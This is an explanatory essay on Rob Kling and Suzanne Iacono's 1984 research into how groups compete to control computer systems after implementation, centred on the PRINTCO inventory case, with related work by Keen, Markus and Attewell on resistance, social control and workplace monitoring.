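# Rob Kling and Suzanne Iacono on controlling information systems after implementation

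## What researchers knew about the politics of computer systems before 1984

In 1984 Rob Kling and Suzanne Iacono, of the University of California, Irvine, published two papers about what happens to a computer system after an organization starts using it. In one, published in *Communications of the ACM*, they argue that groups inside the organization keep competing to control the system. In the other, published in the *Journal of Social Issues*, they examine how shared computer records change who can hold whom to account at work. By then, a few researchers, including Kling, had spent several years studying computing as politics as well as engineering.

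Kling trained in electrical engineering and computer science and came to Irvine in 1973. There he joined Kenneth Kraemer, a city planner, and James Danziger, a political scientist, in the Urban Information Systems project (URBIS), a National Science Foundation-funded study of computing in American city governments. King (2004) recalls in *Rob Kling and the Irvine School* that Kling had little interest in how designers meant a system to work and wanted to know how it affected people's tasks. Iacono was a graduate student on his next project, on routine computer use by people who were not computer specialists.

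### Computer-based information systems and the shared record

Kling and Iacono wrote about computer-based information systems (CBIS), by which they meant the software, equipment and data that an organization uses to run its work, and the people who operate them. Implementation means putting such a system into use, and the period "after implementation" is the years when people use, alter and extend it.

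The most important type of CBIS for the 1984 papers is material requirements planning (MRP), software that uses the production plan to work out which parts to order, how many and when. For example, if a factory plans to build 100 printers with two motors each, and its stock record shows 60 motors, the software calculates an order for 140. If the supplier needs four weeks to deliver, the software dates the order at least four weeks before assembly begins.

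The calculation depends on the figure of 60 being correct. Suppose the shelf holds only 40 motors, because someone took 20 for repairs and didn't record the withdrawal. The factory will then have 180 motors, enough for 90 printers, and ten printers will sit unfinished. The stores staff have to keep the record correct, but the purchasing department buys from it, production supervisors plan the assembly line around it, and the finance department uses it to value the stock, so a mistake in the storeroom affects people who never go there. In *Implementation Politics*, Markus (1981) describes a real factory, under the name Athens, whose books showed an inventory loss of more than a million dollars. The loss existed only on paper and was entirely due to poor record-keeping.

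### The case for efficiency

Most writing about computers in organizations started from the assumption that firms adopted systems to cut costs or improve decisions, and that the systems would do so if managers ran the project well. In *The Web of Computing*, Kling and Scacchi (1982) called this the "discrete-entity" model because it treats a computer or program as something an analyst can assess apart from the organization around it. Analysts using this model assume that buyers can largely identify a system's costs and benefits in advance, that programmers, training and machine time are available when needed, and that the organization's official goals and procedures are a good guide to what its staff do. If the system disappoints, they look for a separate fault, such as a computer that was too small, inadequate managers or uninterested users.

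Kling and Scacchi showed the model at its most persuasive through the story of Audiola, an audio equipment maker that installs an inventory system in 1975. Within a year, its stock records rise from 80 to 94 percent accuracy, the value of its stock falls by a fifth, five clerical jobs disappear and the system has paid for itself. Audiola is a composite of several organizations, so its figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. Textbooks of the period were full of similar cases.

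The practical advice that went with this view was to win top managers' support and involve future users in the design. Kling thought much of the optimism had never been tested against evidence. According to AcaWiki's *Social Analyses of Computing*, a summary of his 1980 survey of the field, the "systems rationalists" of the 1950s and 1960s had mainly speculated about what computers would do to the workplace, while the researchers he called "segmented institutionalists" had found evidence of political uses. Kling and Scacchi drew up the discrete-entity model themselves, from other people's work, as a foil. They granted that hardly any analyst ignores social context completely, and that the model is sometimes useful because it requires much less information.

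### Riverville

In the autumn of 1974, Kling visited Chattanooga, Tennessee, which he disguised as "Riverville", to study the Urban Management Information System (UMIS), a computer system for tracking welfare clients. He compared what was promised for it with what happened in practice. About 150 public and private agencies in the city offered health and welfare services, and each had kept its own forms and records. Under UMIS, staff at a neighborhood center registered clients once and referred them to suitable agencies, which were then to report the services they had provided. In principle, the city could follow a person from the first application to the last service.

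In *Automating a Service Bureaucracy*, Kling (1977) drew nine goals from the project's documents. They included following clients so that nobody got lost, eliminating duplicate records and services, tightening control over welfare funds, and evaluating social programs. The benefits he could confirm were more modest. Clients of the city's own agencies no longer filled in a new application form at each office. Agency heads received monthly statistics that clerks had previously spent days compiling. The manager of a minibus service for the poor used a table of destinations and passengers' incomes to decide which trip requests to accept when seats were short.

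Caseworkers got much less from UMIS. An entry might record that a client had received counseling, but not what the counseling concerned or how it ended, so caseworkers went on keeping their own files. The state welfare office, which received about 20 percent of the centers' referrals, would not complete the forms, so a large share of referrals went untracked. UMIS also did no cost accounting, which made the promised control over funds hard to believe. Much of the coordination that people credited to the computer came instead from the mayor's 1972 merger of all but one of the city-supported agencies into a single division.

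The system did have one effect that its designers had not listed. Auditors from the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which funded some of the programs, trusted "data which comes out of a computer" more than counts made by hand. The head of the minibus service told Kling that the auditors used to assume he inflated his figures, but now took them as the starting point for discussion. Kling found this odd, since clerks could make mistakes in either kind of count. One manager had already complained to him that a hurried staff member at a center had filled in worker numbers at random. By the time Kling published the case in *Communications of the ACM*, as *Automated Welfare Client-Tracking and Service Integration* (1978), his main finding had become that the system's major impact was to make the agencies more attractive to their funders, with its effect on their internal efficiency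 second.

The evidence from this case is limited. The 1977 report describes a two-day visit and a small set of interviews, and Kling wrote there that he could not tell which of his examples were typical. The city had no records of how much duplication existed before UMIS, so nobody could measure whether UMIS had reduced it. Kling was also a forceful interviewer. In *Rob Kling Remembered*, Kraemer (2004) writes that he sometimes felt Kling was "badgering the witness", though he later decided that Kling was pressing people past the stock answers they had picked up from the press. King's retelling is also starker than Kling's account. King writes that social workers seldom used the system and that agencies protected their independence by ignoring it. Kling reported that the neighborhood centers and the city's agencies used it regularly, and that the agencies that stayed out often had their own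 computer system or little need for the reports.

Kling used a glowing brochure from the computer's manufacturer as the starting point for the paper. Before the paper was published, two industry members of the URBIS advisory board threatened to resign over what they saw as an attack on their business. Kling removed the openly critical language. Kraemer says this changed the paper's style but not its substance.

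### Why people fight a system

Riverville showed that a system could serve purposes absent from its official description. Peter Keen, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied how people prevent a system from being implemented at all. In *Information Systems and Organizational Change*, a working paper whose title he reused for a 1981 article, Keen (1980) asked why so many technically sound systems fail in organizations. His general answer was "social inertia", which he attributed to four causes. Formal information plays a small part in most decisions. People simplify problems and rely on experience. Complex organizations change in small steps. Finally, data are a political resource, so a new system that redistributes them threatens those who drew influence from holding them.

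The fourth cause produces active opposition, which Keen called counter-implementation. Skilled opponents rarely say no, because it is safer to delay, or to say "great idea — but let's do it properly!" and add aims to the project until nobody can agree on it. Keen's best example comes from an American state whose legislature had demanded measures of teachers' performance. The state's education department, siding with the teachers' unions, proposed six ambitious programs and held about 30 public meetings under the title "The Search for Consensus". The meetings generated 44 measures, and the program failed.

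Keen wrote that many innovations are "dumb ideas" and that people in different departments honestly disagree about what the organization needs, so he did not regard all such opposition as selfish. He recommended giving the project political strength through a steering committee and a senior "fixer" with the authority to negotiate. The paper is stronger on tactics than on evidence, because it relies on other researchers' cases and on Keen's unfinished study of state education agencies. He noted that few political studies of information systems existed and named the Irvine group's among them.

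M. Lynne Markus, also at MIT, tried to predict where resistance would appear. In *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, a working paper that shares its title with her better-known 1983 article on management information systems (MIS), Markus (1980) defined power as the ability to get one's way against opposition. She advised analysts to compare who holds power before a system arrives with who would hold it if everyone used the system exactly as its designers intended. She expected people to tend to resist a system if they would lose power and to accept it if they would gain power. A department may fight a system that gives it more information than it ever had, because control over data matters more than access to it. Markus also expected people to resist more strongly when they lose power to a peer than when they lose it to a superior.

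Her first case was an accounting system at a large chemical and energy company. Accountants in each division had kept their own transaction records and sent summaries to headquarters, which let them explain away anything unusual before others saw it. The new system put every transaction into one database controlled by the corporate accountants, who could now examine a division's figures whenever they liked. The corporate accountants were delighted, but in one division the accountants kept their old ledgers alongside the system for two years, until someone carried them away. An accountant in another division complained that the system was "running people rather than people utilizing the system".

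Markus accepted that technical faults and a lack of user participation could also explain the divisional accountants' resistance, but she argued that they could not explain what happened before the design began or after the first protests. Her second case separates the explanations better, because two factories received the same production-planning system. Athens cast metal aircraft parts and shipped them to a second plant, Capital City, for finishing. Headquarters backed the project, and both plants could help design the system. Capital City accepted it, but Athens resisted it for about two years, even though the inventory component closely resembled a program that Athens already used.

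Markus argued that Athens resisted the system because it let Capital City, which depended on castings that often arrived late, see how far behind schedule Athens was. Capital City's own production controller gave up little, because others saw only the numbers he chose to enter. He told Markus he knew that one entry of 500 was "really a 100". Athens accepted the system in 1979, when orders increased and its schedulers could no longer keep track of the work in their heads.

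This explanation is persuasive, but it was made after the fact. Division managers had expected the trouble at Capital City, and Markus conceded that, based on the system's centralizing design alone, one would expect resistance at both plants. A scheduler at Athens explained the difference more simply, saying that Capital City had staff to run the system full-time and check errors on the factory floor, while Athens, after heavy layoffs, did not.

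Kling and Scacchi built that sort of reason into a general "web" model, in which a computer system includes the staff, skills, procedures and organizational relationships that keep it going. An organization never has all of these in the quantity or quality it wants, so what the system can do at any moment depends on the supporting resources available and on commitments that people made years earlier. Later in the Audiola example, the employees who understood the inventory system leave for better jobs, and low salaries and routine programming work make it hard to attract new programmers. New hires need 6 to 18 months to learn the equipment because the firm once bought its computer from a minor manufacturer. When the firm later adds a module for tracking unfinished work, the reports disagree with what is happening on the factory floor, and the production controllers resort to scheduling by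 hand.

### What happened after installation

The opponents Keen describes want to block a project, capture it or take the credit for it, and most of their maneuvering ends once the system runs. Most political studies stopped at about the same point. Markus is a partial exception, since she followed both of her systems for several years after they started up and took a system's whole life as her unit of analysis. But her cases center on whether people would accept a system that someone else had designed. She had less to say about a system that staff already accept and cannot easily do without, where people dispute who decides how to change it. Kling and Iacono found such a system at PRINTCO, a manufacturer of computer printers.

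## How managers kept control of a working inventory system at PRINTCO

PRINTCO designed, made and sold dot matrix printers for minicomputers and small business computers. It shipped its first printers in 1975. Demand was fairly steady at 12,000 to 15,000 printers a year in the late 1970s, and the company then grew very quickly in the 1980s. Several departments had heavily used a shared computerized inventory control system, built around MRP software, for six years.

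In *The Control of Information Systems Developments After Implementation* (1984), Kling and Iacono used PRINTCO to study who decides how a working system changes. The paper appeared in the December issue of *Communications of the ACM*. They also wrote a long abstract of it, *The Politics of Efficiency* (1984), for that year's International Conference on Information Systems. The abstract contains the whole argument but no dated account of events. The dates and details of the study come from a later paper, *Computer Systems as Institutions* (Iacono and Kling, 1988), in which they returned to PRINTCO to explain why an attempt to replace the system had failed.

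According to the 1988 paper, PRINTCO had about 800 employees, and the research consisted of 44 detailed interviews with 40 people over 18 months. The 1984 abstract describes the research only as an extensive case study of a medium-sized firm. The interviewees came from various departments and levels of authority, but all of them either used the MRP system or controlled resources for it, so the study covers people with a stake in the system much better than the rest of the company. The research grant has a 1981 number, so interviewees were probably describing the system's first years from memory.

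### Two attempts to replace the system

PRINTCO's managers started running a simple MRP system in 1977 so that parts would be there when the factory needed them, but not so early that expensive stock piled up. The system did what they had hoped. As the firm grew, they wanted more from it, such as capacity planning, which means checking whether the factory has the machines and labor to carry out the production plan. An informal committee chose a new package to suit the users in manufacturing. The package ran on a Data General minicomputer, but PRINTCO had an IBM System 34, so the firm had to change its computer as well as its software.

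The DP department began the conversion in 1980 and expected to finish in a year, but after 18 months it had not finished. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Iacono and Kling say the effort lasted two years.) The hardware vendors offered help by telephone but little on site. Many of the old programs had no documentation, and some of the programmers who had patched them over the years had left. The remaining staff were afraid to make large changes because they didn't know how some of the modules interacted. The managers who picked the equipment went back to their ordinary work as soon as they had bought it, and only began asking hard questions about a year later.

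The senior vice president of manufacturing saw a crisis coming and set up a steering committee to direct the DP manager. The committee gave him schedules, which he missed. It then spent six months looking for a replacement, found few acceptable candidates, and hired a man whose managerial skills were stronger than his technical ones. The new manager promptly ended the conversion. By then the committee's members had resigned themselves to selling the new hardware and losing what they had spent on the software.

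The new manager and the committee agreed to improve the old MRP system on the System 34 instead. DP added memory, upgraded the disk and installed enough ports for 13 people to log on at once. The committee set the department's priorities, and anyone who wanted new programming now had to send it a written request for approval. But the DP manager soon began seeking support to buy a more sophisticated computer, an IBM System 38. The committee saw little progress on the improvements it had asked for, and after ten months it fired him.

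This time the committee promoted someone from within the firm, putting the manager of engineering services in charge of DP with the new title of operations director. Almost immediately, PRINTCO decided to buy a different IBM computer, the 4331, along with MRP software that the committee liked, and started a second conversion. The firm hired consultants and more programmers. DP also took on projects for other departments so that they would stop complaining. Iacono and Kling describe the department by then as larger and more successful, but they don't report whether it completed the second conversion.

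### The engineers' microcomputers

The other departments had good reason to complain, because DP's staff had avoided requests from anyone outside manufacturing while working on the first conversion. Several departments responded by salvaging small DEC LSI-11 computers from discarded test equipment and having their own staff upgrade them into usable machines. Soon the firm had six to ten of these machines, and an employee in the test equipment area became the informal expert on running and programming them.

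Engineers were prominent in this "micro-revolution", as Kling and Iacono call it. Managers had excluded them from the discussions about the conversion and then from the steering committee. Their independence lasted a year before PRINTCO put computing equipment and programming back under DP's control.

Kling and Iacono give slightly different accounts of this episode. In the 1984 abstract, they write that the manufacturing managers released substantial control over computing and "rapidly regained control when they appreciated its scale". In 1988 they write that nobody had paid much attention to the machines because of the trouble in DP, which makes the loss of control sound more like an oversight than a concession. The managers also took a year to regain control, which is not especially rapid. Kling and Iacono don't explain in either account how the managers took control back, or what happened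 to the programs that the engineers had written.

### Why groups compete over computing

Kling and Iacono start their argument from the scarcity of what they call computing infrastructure, the resources and procedures that make a system usable. This includes training, a say in how the organization sets priorities, and access to programmers, terminals and reports. No organization has enough to give everyone what they want at once, so the infrastructure at any moment is "structured, but not for everyone's simultaneous convenience".

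Kling (1993), in *Behind the Terminal*, later gave an example of how an apparent improvement can shift resources from one group to another. Suppose the professors in a university department use IBM PCs with dot matrix printers, while the office staff use Macintoshes and share the laser printers. The department replaces two of the dot matrix printers with laser printers, which makes it look better off on its equipment list. But if the laser printers do not work properly with the professors' software, the professors have two fewer printers to share and the office staff have two more.

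Programmers' time seems to have been the scarcest resource at PRINTCO. The first DP manager was originally the department's only member, and even after he hired staff he spent most of his energy on programming. Requests came in informally, and the people who got served were often those who knew a programmer. Most of the work was routine reports for manufacturing, with an occasional one for finance. Engineers who needed programs had the lowest priority before the conversion began, and little chance of getting any once it had begun.

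People in different lines of work also want different things from the same computers. PRINTCO's manufacturing staff wanted a sophisticated on-line system for planning parts, its engineers wanted machines they could program themselves, and its second DP manager wanted a System 38. Each choice would have taken the firm's computing in a different direction. Kling and Iacono use the term "developmental trajectory" for the sequence of social and technical arrangements that a system has passed through and may pass through next. A system usually has more than one possible next step, and groups disagree about which to take.

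The key actors are the people with enough influence to affect that choice. At PRINTCO they were mainly a coalition of manufacturing managers, who campaigned for the trajectory they preferred. Kling and Iacono use "campaign" to mean a sustained effort, which may last for years, to win support for one set of computing arrangements and to quiet opposition to it. The staff at PRINTCO had accepted MRP long before, and they were competing over what it would become.

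### How the managers campaigned

Campaigns have a structural side, which concerns the standard arrangements for providing computing services and how they become part of everyday work. PRINTCO's steering committee is the clearest example. Once it existed, people who wanted a new report had to write a request and wait for the committee to approve it, whereas before they could ask a programmer directly. The managers who had chosen the failed package made themselves formal members of the committee, so the same people now set DP's priorities and hired and fired its manager.

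The new rules also had a practical purpose. The second DP manager assigned work by programmers' skills and availability instead of their friendships, hoping the department could then handle larger projects. With its conversion stalled, the firm clearly needed some such change. But under the rules, the engineers had no vote on whether anyone would write their programs, because they had no seat on the committee.

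The ideological side of a campaign is the effort to persuade others to see the organization in a way that makes the preferred arrangements look legitimate. At PRINTCO, the managers justified their plans on grounds of efficiency. They argued that a firm that spends heavily on parts should manage them closely, and that a better MRP system was the way to do it. A production manager who asks for help controlling inventory will get a better hearing than one who asks for control over the programmers.

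In their 1988 paper, Iacono and Kling report what the managers decided but hardly anything about how they argued for it, and they quote none of their 40 interviewees. This makes it hard to tell whether people in other departments came to share the managers' view or were outvoted. The engineers who built their own machines don't appear to have been convinced.

A group that gets the arrangements it wants tends to extend them gradually, and over the years people come to take them for granted. By then the organization has invested so much money and belief in them that a radical change may cost too much. At PRINTCO, for instance, programmers had become skilled at producing manufacturing's reports and had tailored the MRP system to the factory. The staff wanted any replacement to keep all of the system's strengths.

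It's worth being precise about what was costly to reverse. After the first conversion failed, the managers gave up the Data General computer and its software, at a loss. They did not give up on running the factory through MRP. Their next plan was to improve the old MRP system and the one after that was to buy a new one. The firm could abandon a particular machine more easily than a way of working that several departments had organized themselves around. (In 1988 the authors went further and argued that these settled arrangements were also the reason the conversion had failed.)

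Kling and Iacono object to the idea that computer systems "evolve", because the word suggests that a system improves by itself as technology advances and needs change. The MRP system at PRINTCO changed, or failed to change, because particular people kept putting effort into it and prevented other projects from getting the same resources.

### Were the managers simply trying to be efficient?

Competent managers with no interest in power might have made the same decisions. The company was growing and had outgrown its simple inventory system. The managers who relied on it most chose a better one, and when the project went badly they supervised it more closely. They replaced a DP manager who missed his deadlines and then another who pursued his own plans. They also put scattered salvaged computers, which depended on one informal expert, under the department responsible for computing.

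Kling and Iacono write that the struggle for control might look "perverse" if power had been the only issue, but that the coalition combined its bids for control with policies that could make the factory more efficient. They also acknowledge that PRINTCO grew rapidly, made good profits and, by common standards, implemented its system adequately.

Kling and Iacono argue that efficiency wasn't the managers' whole motive, because they tried so few ways of achieving it. Managers who cared only about the cost of parts could, for example, have pressed suppliers to deliver faster, asked designers to use the same parts in more printers, or had the storeroom counted more often. Kling and Iacono found that the managers instead kept to a narrow range of measures, mostly tied to the computerized inventory system, where they also had the most influence. Kling and Iacono conclude that the language of efficiency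 was both "real" and an acceptable justification for gaining influence in the organization.

This argument is sensible but not strong, because it depends on there having been other promising ways to save money, and Kling and Iacono don't name any in their abstract that the managers passed over. The managers' narrow focus also has an innocent explanation. Keen had already argued that people rely on experience and that complex organizations change in small steps. Managers who had spent six years with an MRP system would probably look there first for improvements, whether or not they wanted control. Because every interviewee used the MRP system or controlled resources for it, the researchers were also less likely to hear about savings that people had pursued elsewhere.

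Two other events support the political reading somewhat better. The first is the firing of the second DP manager. He had been pushing for a new computer, and almost as soon as he was gone, the firm decided to buy a different one. The disagreement therefore looks more like one about who would choose the computer, since it can't have been mainly about whether PRINTCO needed one. Still, he had made little progress on the work the committee had given him, and the 4331 came with software that suited the manufacturing staff, so his dismissal may have had ordinary reasons as well.

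The exclusion of the engineers is harder to explain as efficiency. PRINTCO was struggling to hire programmers, while its engineering departments already had people who could set up and support computers with very little money. Iacono and Kling note that the firm never used those skills during the conversion. A coalition protecting its position would exclude the engineers, but so would busy managers who thought of MRP as manufacturing's business and never considered asking an engineer. The committee later put the manager of engineering services in charge of DP, which counts against the idea that it was determined to keep engineering out.

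The PRINTCO case shows that an appeal to efficiency doesn't settle whose work the organization should make efficient. A faster parts-planning system and a program for the engineers might both have saved money, and someone had to decide which came first. A single case like this can't show how much the managers wanted efficiency and how much they wanted control, because for most of the period both motives led to the same decisions. Evidence that the managers turned down a cheaper arrangement because it gave power to someone else would help separate the two. Kling and Iacono don't give the costs of the alternatives, or compare PRINTCO's inventory before and after 1977, in either the abstract or the 1988 paper.

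### The limits of the managers' control

The coalition dominated computing at PRINTCO, but Kling and Iacono stress that it had "neither perfect information nor total control". It could choose a computer, set the programmers' priorities and dismiss the head of DP, but it couldn't make the conversion work, and it hired a DP manager who then campaigned for a machine it didn't want. In 1988, citing the *Communications of the ACM* paper, Iacono and Kling wrote more generally that powerful groups can try to influence how a system develops even when they can't control the results.

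These failures make the account more believable, since few organizations contain a group that always gets its way. They also make the theory harder to test, because almost any sequence of events will fit if a coalition's successes count as evidence of its power and its failures only as evidence that power has limits. The argument would be hard to defend if many different groups had made the important decisions about a system, with no group's needs regularly put first. At PRINTCO, however, both conversions were meant to give manufacturing the software it wanted, and in the months between them the programmers followed the steering committee's priorities.

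## How shared computer records changed who could hold whom to account

PRINTCO's steering committee decided which programs the DP department would write, but an inventory system also depends on people in several departments keeping its records correct. Kling and Iacono's other 1984 paper, *Computing as an Occasion for Social Control*, is about how people in those departments get each other to do this. Social control means the ways people get others to follow an organization's rules and expectations. In a factory that uses MRP, one such rule is that anyone who takes a part from the storeroom records it.

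Kling and the philosopher Charles Dunlop later summarized the 1984 study in a single paragraph of a draft article, *Key Controversies About Computerization and White Collar Worklife* (1992). They wrote that the study concerned complex inventory control systems in manufacturing firms and compared three models of how people at work control one another. They didn't give the number of firms, say whether PRINTCO was one of them, or describe any incidents the researchers observed. A version of the draft appeared in *The Information Society* as *Controversies about computerization and the character of white collar worklife* (1993).

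### Did computers tighten control or loosen it?

Much of the debate about computers and control at work went back to Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that the logic of capitalism requires owners and managers to keep increasing their control over workers to cut labor costs. If he was right, managers would use computers for the same purpose.

Writers who followed Braverman extended the claim to offices. In 1986, Abbe Mowshowitz wrote that "the lessons of the factory" were guiding office automation. Mowshowitz expected clerks to face stricter discipline, and many professionals and managers to lose autonomy gradually as computers broke up their tasks and monitored their work. In 1988, Andrew Clement warned that even personal computers could be "Trojan horses", which firms would bring in as tools of independence and then turn into extensions of the central system. Clement pointed to IBM's attempts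 to make PCs communicate through its mainframes. Something like this happened to PRINTCO's engineers, whose salvaged machines came back under DP's control after a year, but Iacono and Kling don't report that the managers there wanted to monitor the engineers' work.

Others expected computers to give workers more freedom. Vincent Giuliano thought managers would organize "information age" offices in ways that improved people's jobs, and some analysts hoped email would let workers bypass rigid bureaucratic procedures. Kling and Dunlop acknowledge that microcomputers gave many professionals more control over their work in the 1980s, but add that people find it harder to work together when they each choose their own software.

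Braverman's critics said he treated workers as passive. Industrial sociologists had known since at least the 1950s that workers become skilled at undermining the systems managers use to monitor and reward them. The critics also pointed out that managers don't always tighten control to raise productivity, and can instead give workers more responsibility, pay them better or improve morale.

Kling and Dunlop complained instead that most of these writers, including Braverman's critics, had looked only at managers' authority over their subordinates. A shared inventory record is also visible to people in other departments, who depend on it but have no authority over those who keep it. Kling and Iacono wanted to know what these people do when the record is wrong.

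### Three models and twenty missing motors

The three models are managerial authority, lateral negotiation between departments, and what Kling and Iacono called the institutional model. Kling and Dunlop define only the institutional model, so readers have to infer most of what the other two predict from their names and the debate about Braverman. An invented example makes the differences easier to see.

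In the earlier example, the factory needs 200 motors to build 100 printers. Its record shows 60 in stock, so it orders 140. But a repair technician has taken 20 without recording it, which leaves only 40 on the shelf and enough motors for only 90 printers. If someone had corrected the record before the order went out, the factory could have built all 100.

Nobody can spot this error on the screen, because 60 looks as plausible as 40. People discover it only when they count the motors on the shelf or the assembly line runs out of them.

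Under the managerial authority model, supervisors watch their own subordinates. The repair supervisor compares the technician's completed jobs with the stock record, finds withdrawals he didn't record, and tells him to record them in future. If he doesn't, she can discipline him. The assembly supervisor may be the first to notice the shortage, but he can't give the technician orders, so he complains to the factory manager, who tells the repair supervisor to deal with it. This model would be the best explanation if people kept the record correct mainly when their own boss was checking, and if complaints from other departments worked only when they went through a manager with authority over both sides.

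The lateral negotiation model assumes that departments watch the parts of each other's work they depend on, and bargain over them because neither can command the other. Under this model, the assembly supervisor makes a deal directly with the repair supervisor. Repairs will record every motor it takes, and assembly will give up motors for urgent repairs without an argument. If repairs breaks the deal, assembly can stop cooperating on urgent repairs. A researcher would have reason to prefer this model if the arrangements varied with what each department had to offer, and if departments with nothing to trade had to put up with bad records.

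In the institutional model, information can flow up, down and sideways, and people can try to enforce the organization's norms on members of other units. A buyer in the purchasing department who hears about the shortage can tell the technician in the repair shop that everyone has to record what they take. The buyer isn't the technician's boss and offers him nothing in return. The technician complies because he accepts that the rule applies to him and that someone who uses the record to decide what to buy is entitled to insist on it. If the head of repairs had taken the motors, a storeroom clerk could make the same demand of him or her. Evidence for this model would be that people often make such demands, justify them by appealing to a common rule, and get results without offering a favor or getting a manager's help.

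### How to tell the models apart

In all three versions the technician starts recording his withdrawals, so better records wouldn't show which model was correct. A researcher would have to find out who complained, what reason they gave, and what happened if the technician refused.

The institutional model is especially hard to separate from managerial authority. The technician may listen to the buyer only because he knows the factory manager would take the buyer's side. The best test would be a case where managers ignored the rule, or broke it themselves, and the staff enforced it anyway.

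Kling and Dunlop write that the 1984 study compared the models "rigorously" and found "complex patterns of negotiation and control that go beyond the traditional hierarchy". They don't describe a case that would settle the matter, and Kling was assessing his own work. The reference to negotiation suggests that bargaining between departments explained part of what the researchers saw.

Markus attributed the resistance at Athens to the system letting another plant see how late Athens's castings were. This is some independent evidence that it matters whether peers can see each other's records. However, she treated this visibility as a loss of power to a peer, which is closer to the negotiation model than to a shared norm. People can also limit what a shared record reveals, as the other plant's production controller did by entering 500.

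A follower of Braverman could accept everything Kling and Iacono observed and still say that managers were in control. Management presumably made the rule about recording withdrawals, so a buyer who enforces it gives management supervision it doesn't have to pay for. This reply is reasonable, because the institutional model describes who enforces a norm but not who chose it or who benefits. It is weaker if staff can use the record against their managers, as the clerk does with the head of repairs. The buyer may also have her own reasons for wanting correct records, because she is the one who has to find 20 more motors at short notice.

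The model also requires a system that people in different positions can see into. Kling and Dunlop thought its lessons applied to groupware, which is software for sharing messages, calendars and documents, and to any other system that shows people their peers' performance. But Kling (1994) pointed out in *Fair Information Practices with Computer Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW)* that supervisors could listen to the phone calls of travel reservation clerks, who could not listen to their supervisors. Monitoring in research laboratories could be more reciprocal. Kling's example was the "active badge", which tracks where its wearer is. In the laboratory of one of its advocates, people seemed to use the badges with discretion, tracking was mutual, and nobody stored the data for long. Kling thought the same badges could help turn other workplaces into "electronic cages" if the tracking went only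 one way and workers had no choice about it.

### Why an "occasion" for control

Kling and Dunlop don't explain why the title of the 1984 paper calls computing an "occasion" for social control, but the word suits the institutional model. A shared record gives people an opportunity to hold a colleague to a rule, but they may not take it. The buyer in the invented factory might decide that arguing with the repair shop isn't worth the trouble and order 20 extra motors each time. With the same software, the factory would then have more stock but no more control over the technician.

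Kling and Dunlop make a similar distinction in their reply to Clement. They agree that central computer systems offer more possibilities for tightening control over work, but consider it an open question whether such systems require tighter control. In *The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society* (1996), Kling also praised Michael Scott Morton of MIT for treating information technology as something that enables organizational change rather than as a "simple cause".

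The computer still makes a difference. Kling and Dunlop describe the 1984 study as examining how computerization "alters" social control. If the storeroom kept its figures in a ledger behind the counter, the buyer might never see the number 60 and would have nothing to dispute.

### Attewell and the limits of surveillance

Most of the public argument was about a more direct use of computers. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a report for the US Congress, dealt with employers who used computers to measure how fast or accurately people worked. Defenders said that managers had a right to know whether their staff were slacking and needed new ways to find out once work moved from stacks of paper to screens. Critics replied that a manager who walks around the office can talk to people and build some loyalty, while one who stays away and counts keystrokes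 makes them feel constantly judged.

In *Big Brother and the Sweatshop*, which Kling and Dunlop discuss at length, Paul Attewell compared what five theories, including neo-Marxism and industrial sociology, would predict about monitoring. He accepted that managers have, in principle, very strong incentives to learn about and control their subordinates' work, but argued that practical conditions discourage computer surveillance in the vast majority of workplaces.

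One of these conditions is the cost of a mistake relative to the cost of labor. The manager of a group that handles multimillion-dollar investments will care more about the quality of its decisions than about saving a few thousand dollars in salaries. A manager has much more reason to count transactions if labor is the main expense and errors of judgment are unlikely to be disastrous. Attewell's own model also considered a firm's culture, business strategy and labor market. Kling, citing Attewell, wrote in 1994 that clerks were the workers most subject to computerized monitoring and that professionals generally had more autonomy.

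The slow spread of working from home is consistent with Attewell's view. In 1992, Kling and Dunlop knew of no large firm that had moved a large part of its full-time staff to their homes, and they thought managers' desire to keep control was an important reason. Managers who could supervise people adequately through a computer would have had less reason to insist on seeing them in the office. But there were other obstacles, such as the difficulty of arranging meetings.

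Attewell's work doesn't directly conflict with the 1984 paper, because they are about different uses of computers. Attewell asked whether managers would use computers to watch their subordinates. Kling and Iacono studied systems that firms had installed to manage stock but that also happened to show how well people in other departments were doing their jobs. In the invented example, the technician would hear about the missing motors even if the factory had no interest in measuring his speed.

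Attewell's point that managers want to control many resources besides labor helps to explain how this happens. A firm that spends heavily on parts will want accurate stock records, and it can't have them unless everyone who handles the parts follows the rules. In detailed interviews covering a representative sample of about 184 computerized private firms, Rule and Attewell (1989) found that computing appeared to encourage "closer, more precise control by management of organizational affairs". This is compatible with Attewell's point, since organizational affairs include much more than workers' output. The result suggests that managers gained control, so it doesn't support the idea that computers mainly set people free. It also doesn't show whether people in other departments gained any control of their own.

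Kling and Iacono did not claim that people usually take the opportunities that shared records give them, so there is no conflict. Practical conditions can discourage colleagues as well as managers. The buyer has her own work to do, may need a favor from the repair shop next month, and can't be sure that the technician took the motors. To know how much shared records changed accountability, one would need to know how often people in her position complained and how often they let the matter go. Kling and Dunlop give no figures for either.

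## How the authors and later researchers revised the argument

In their two 1984 papers, Iacono and Kling had asked who controls a working system. Four years later, they went back to PRINTCO to ask why managers with the money and authority to replace one had failed to do so. Their new explanation relied less on rivalry between groups and more on skills, habits and old commitments that nobody at the firm had thought of as part of the system.

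### Tools and institutions

Kling and Iacono argued that most writers treated a computer-based information system as a tool, whether or not they liked computers. Some saw it as a way to process information faster, followers of Braverman as a way to control workers, and political analysts as a way to gain influence. All of them assumed that some group could use the system as the group intended.

Iacono and Kling proposed to treat larger systems as institutions, by which they meant social arrangements that "persist and are taken for granted" even when they work badly and some powerful people want to change them. They borrowed the contrast from Philip Selznick, who in 1957 had distinguished organizations that people can dispense with once they have served their purpose from institutions, which aim at permanence. (This use of the word is separate from the institutional model of social control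 in their 1984 paper, which concerns colleagues enforcing rules on one another.)

Kling and Iacono's main example outside PRINTCO was the payments system of the US Social Security Administration. Programmers wrote it in the 1950s in an early language called Autocoder, and it was still largely intact in the early 1980s, when it produced about 40 million checks a month. The agency had tried to overhaul it at least three times in fifteen years and failed. New laws in the late 1970s changed who was eligible for payments, but for at least five years nobody put those changes into the software. This vivid example is weak evidence because Kling and Iacono credit it to a lecture that an IBM employee gave at Irvine in 1983.

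The same agency also showed that habits can persist without software to sustain them. When Medicare became law, the agency took on responsibility for containing health care costs. Its staff were used to judging individual claims and had little interest or expertise in health budgets, so they tried to contain costs by denying claims for unnecessary or uncovered treatment. They kept to familiar procedures even after the Senate Finance Committee criticized them.

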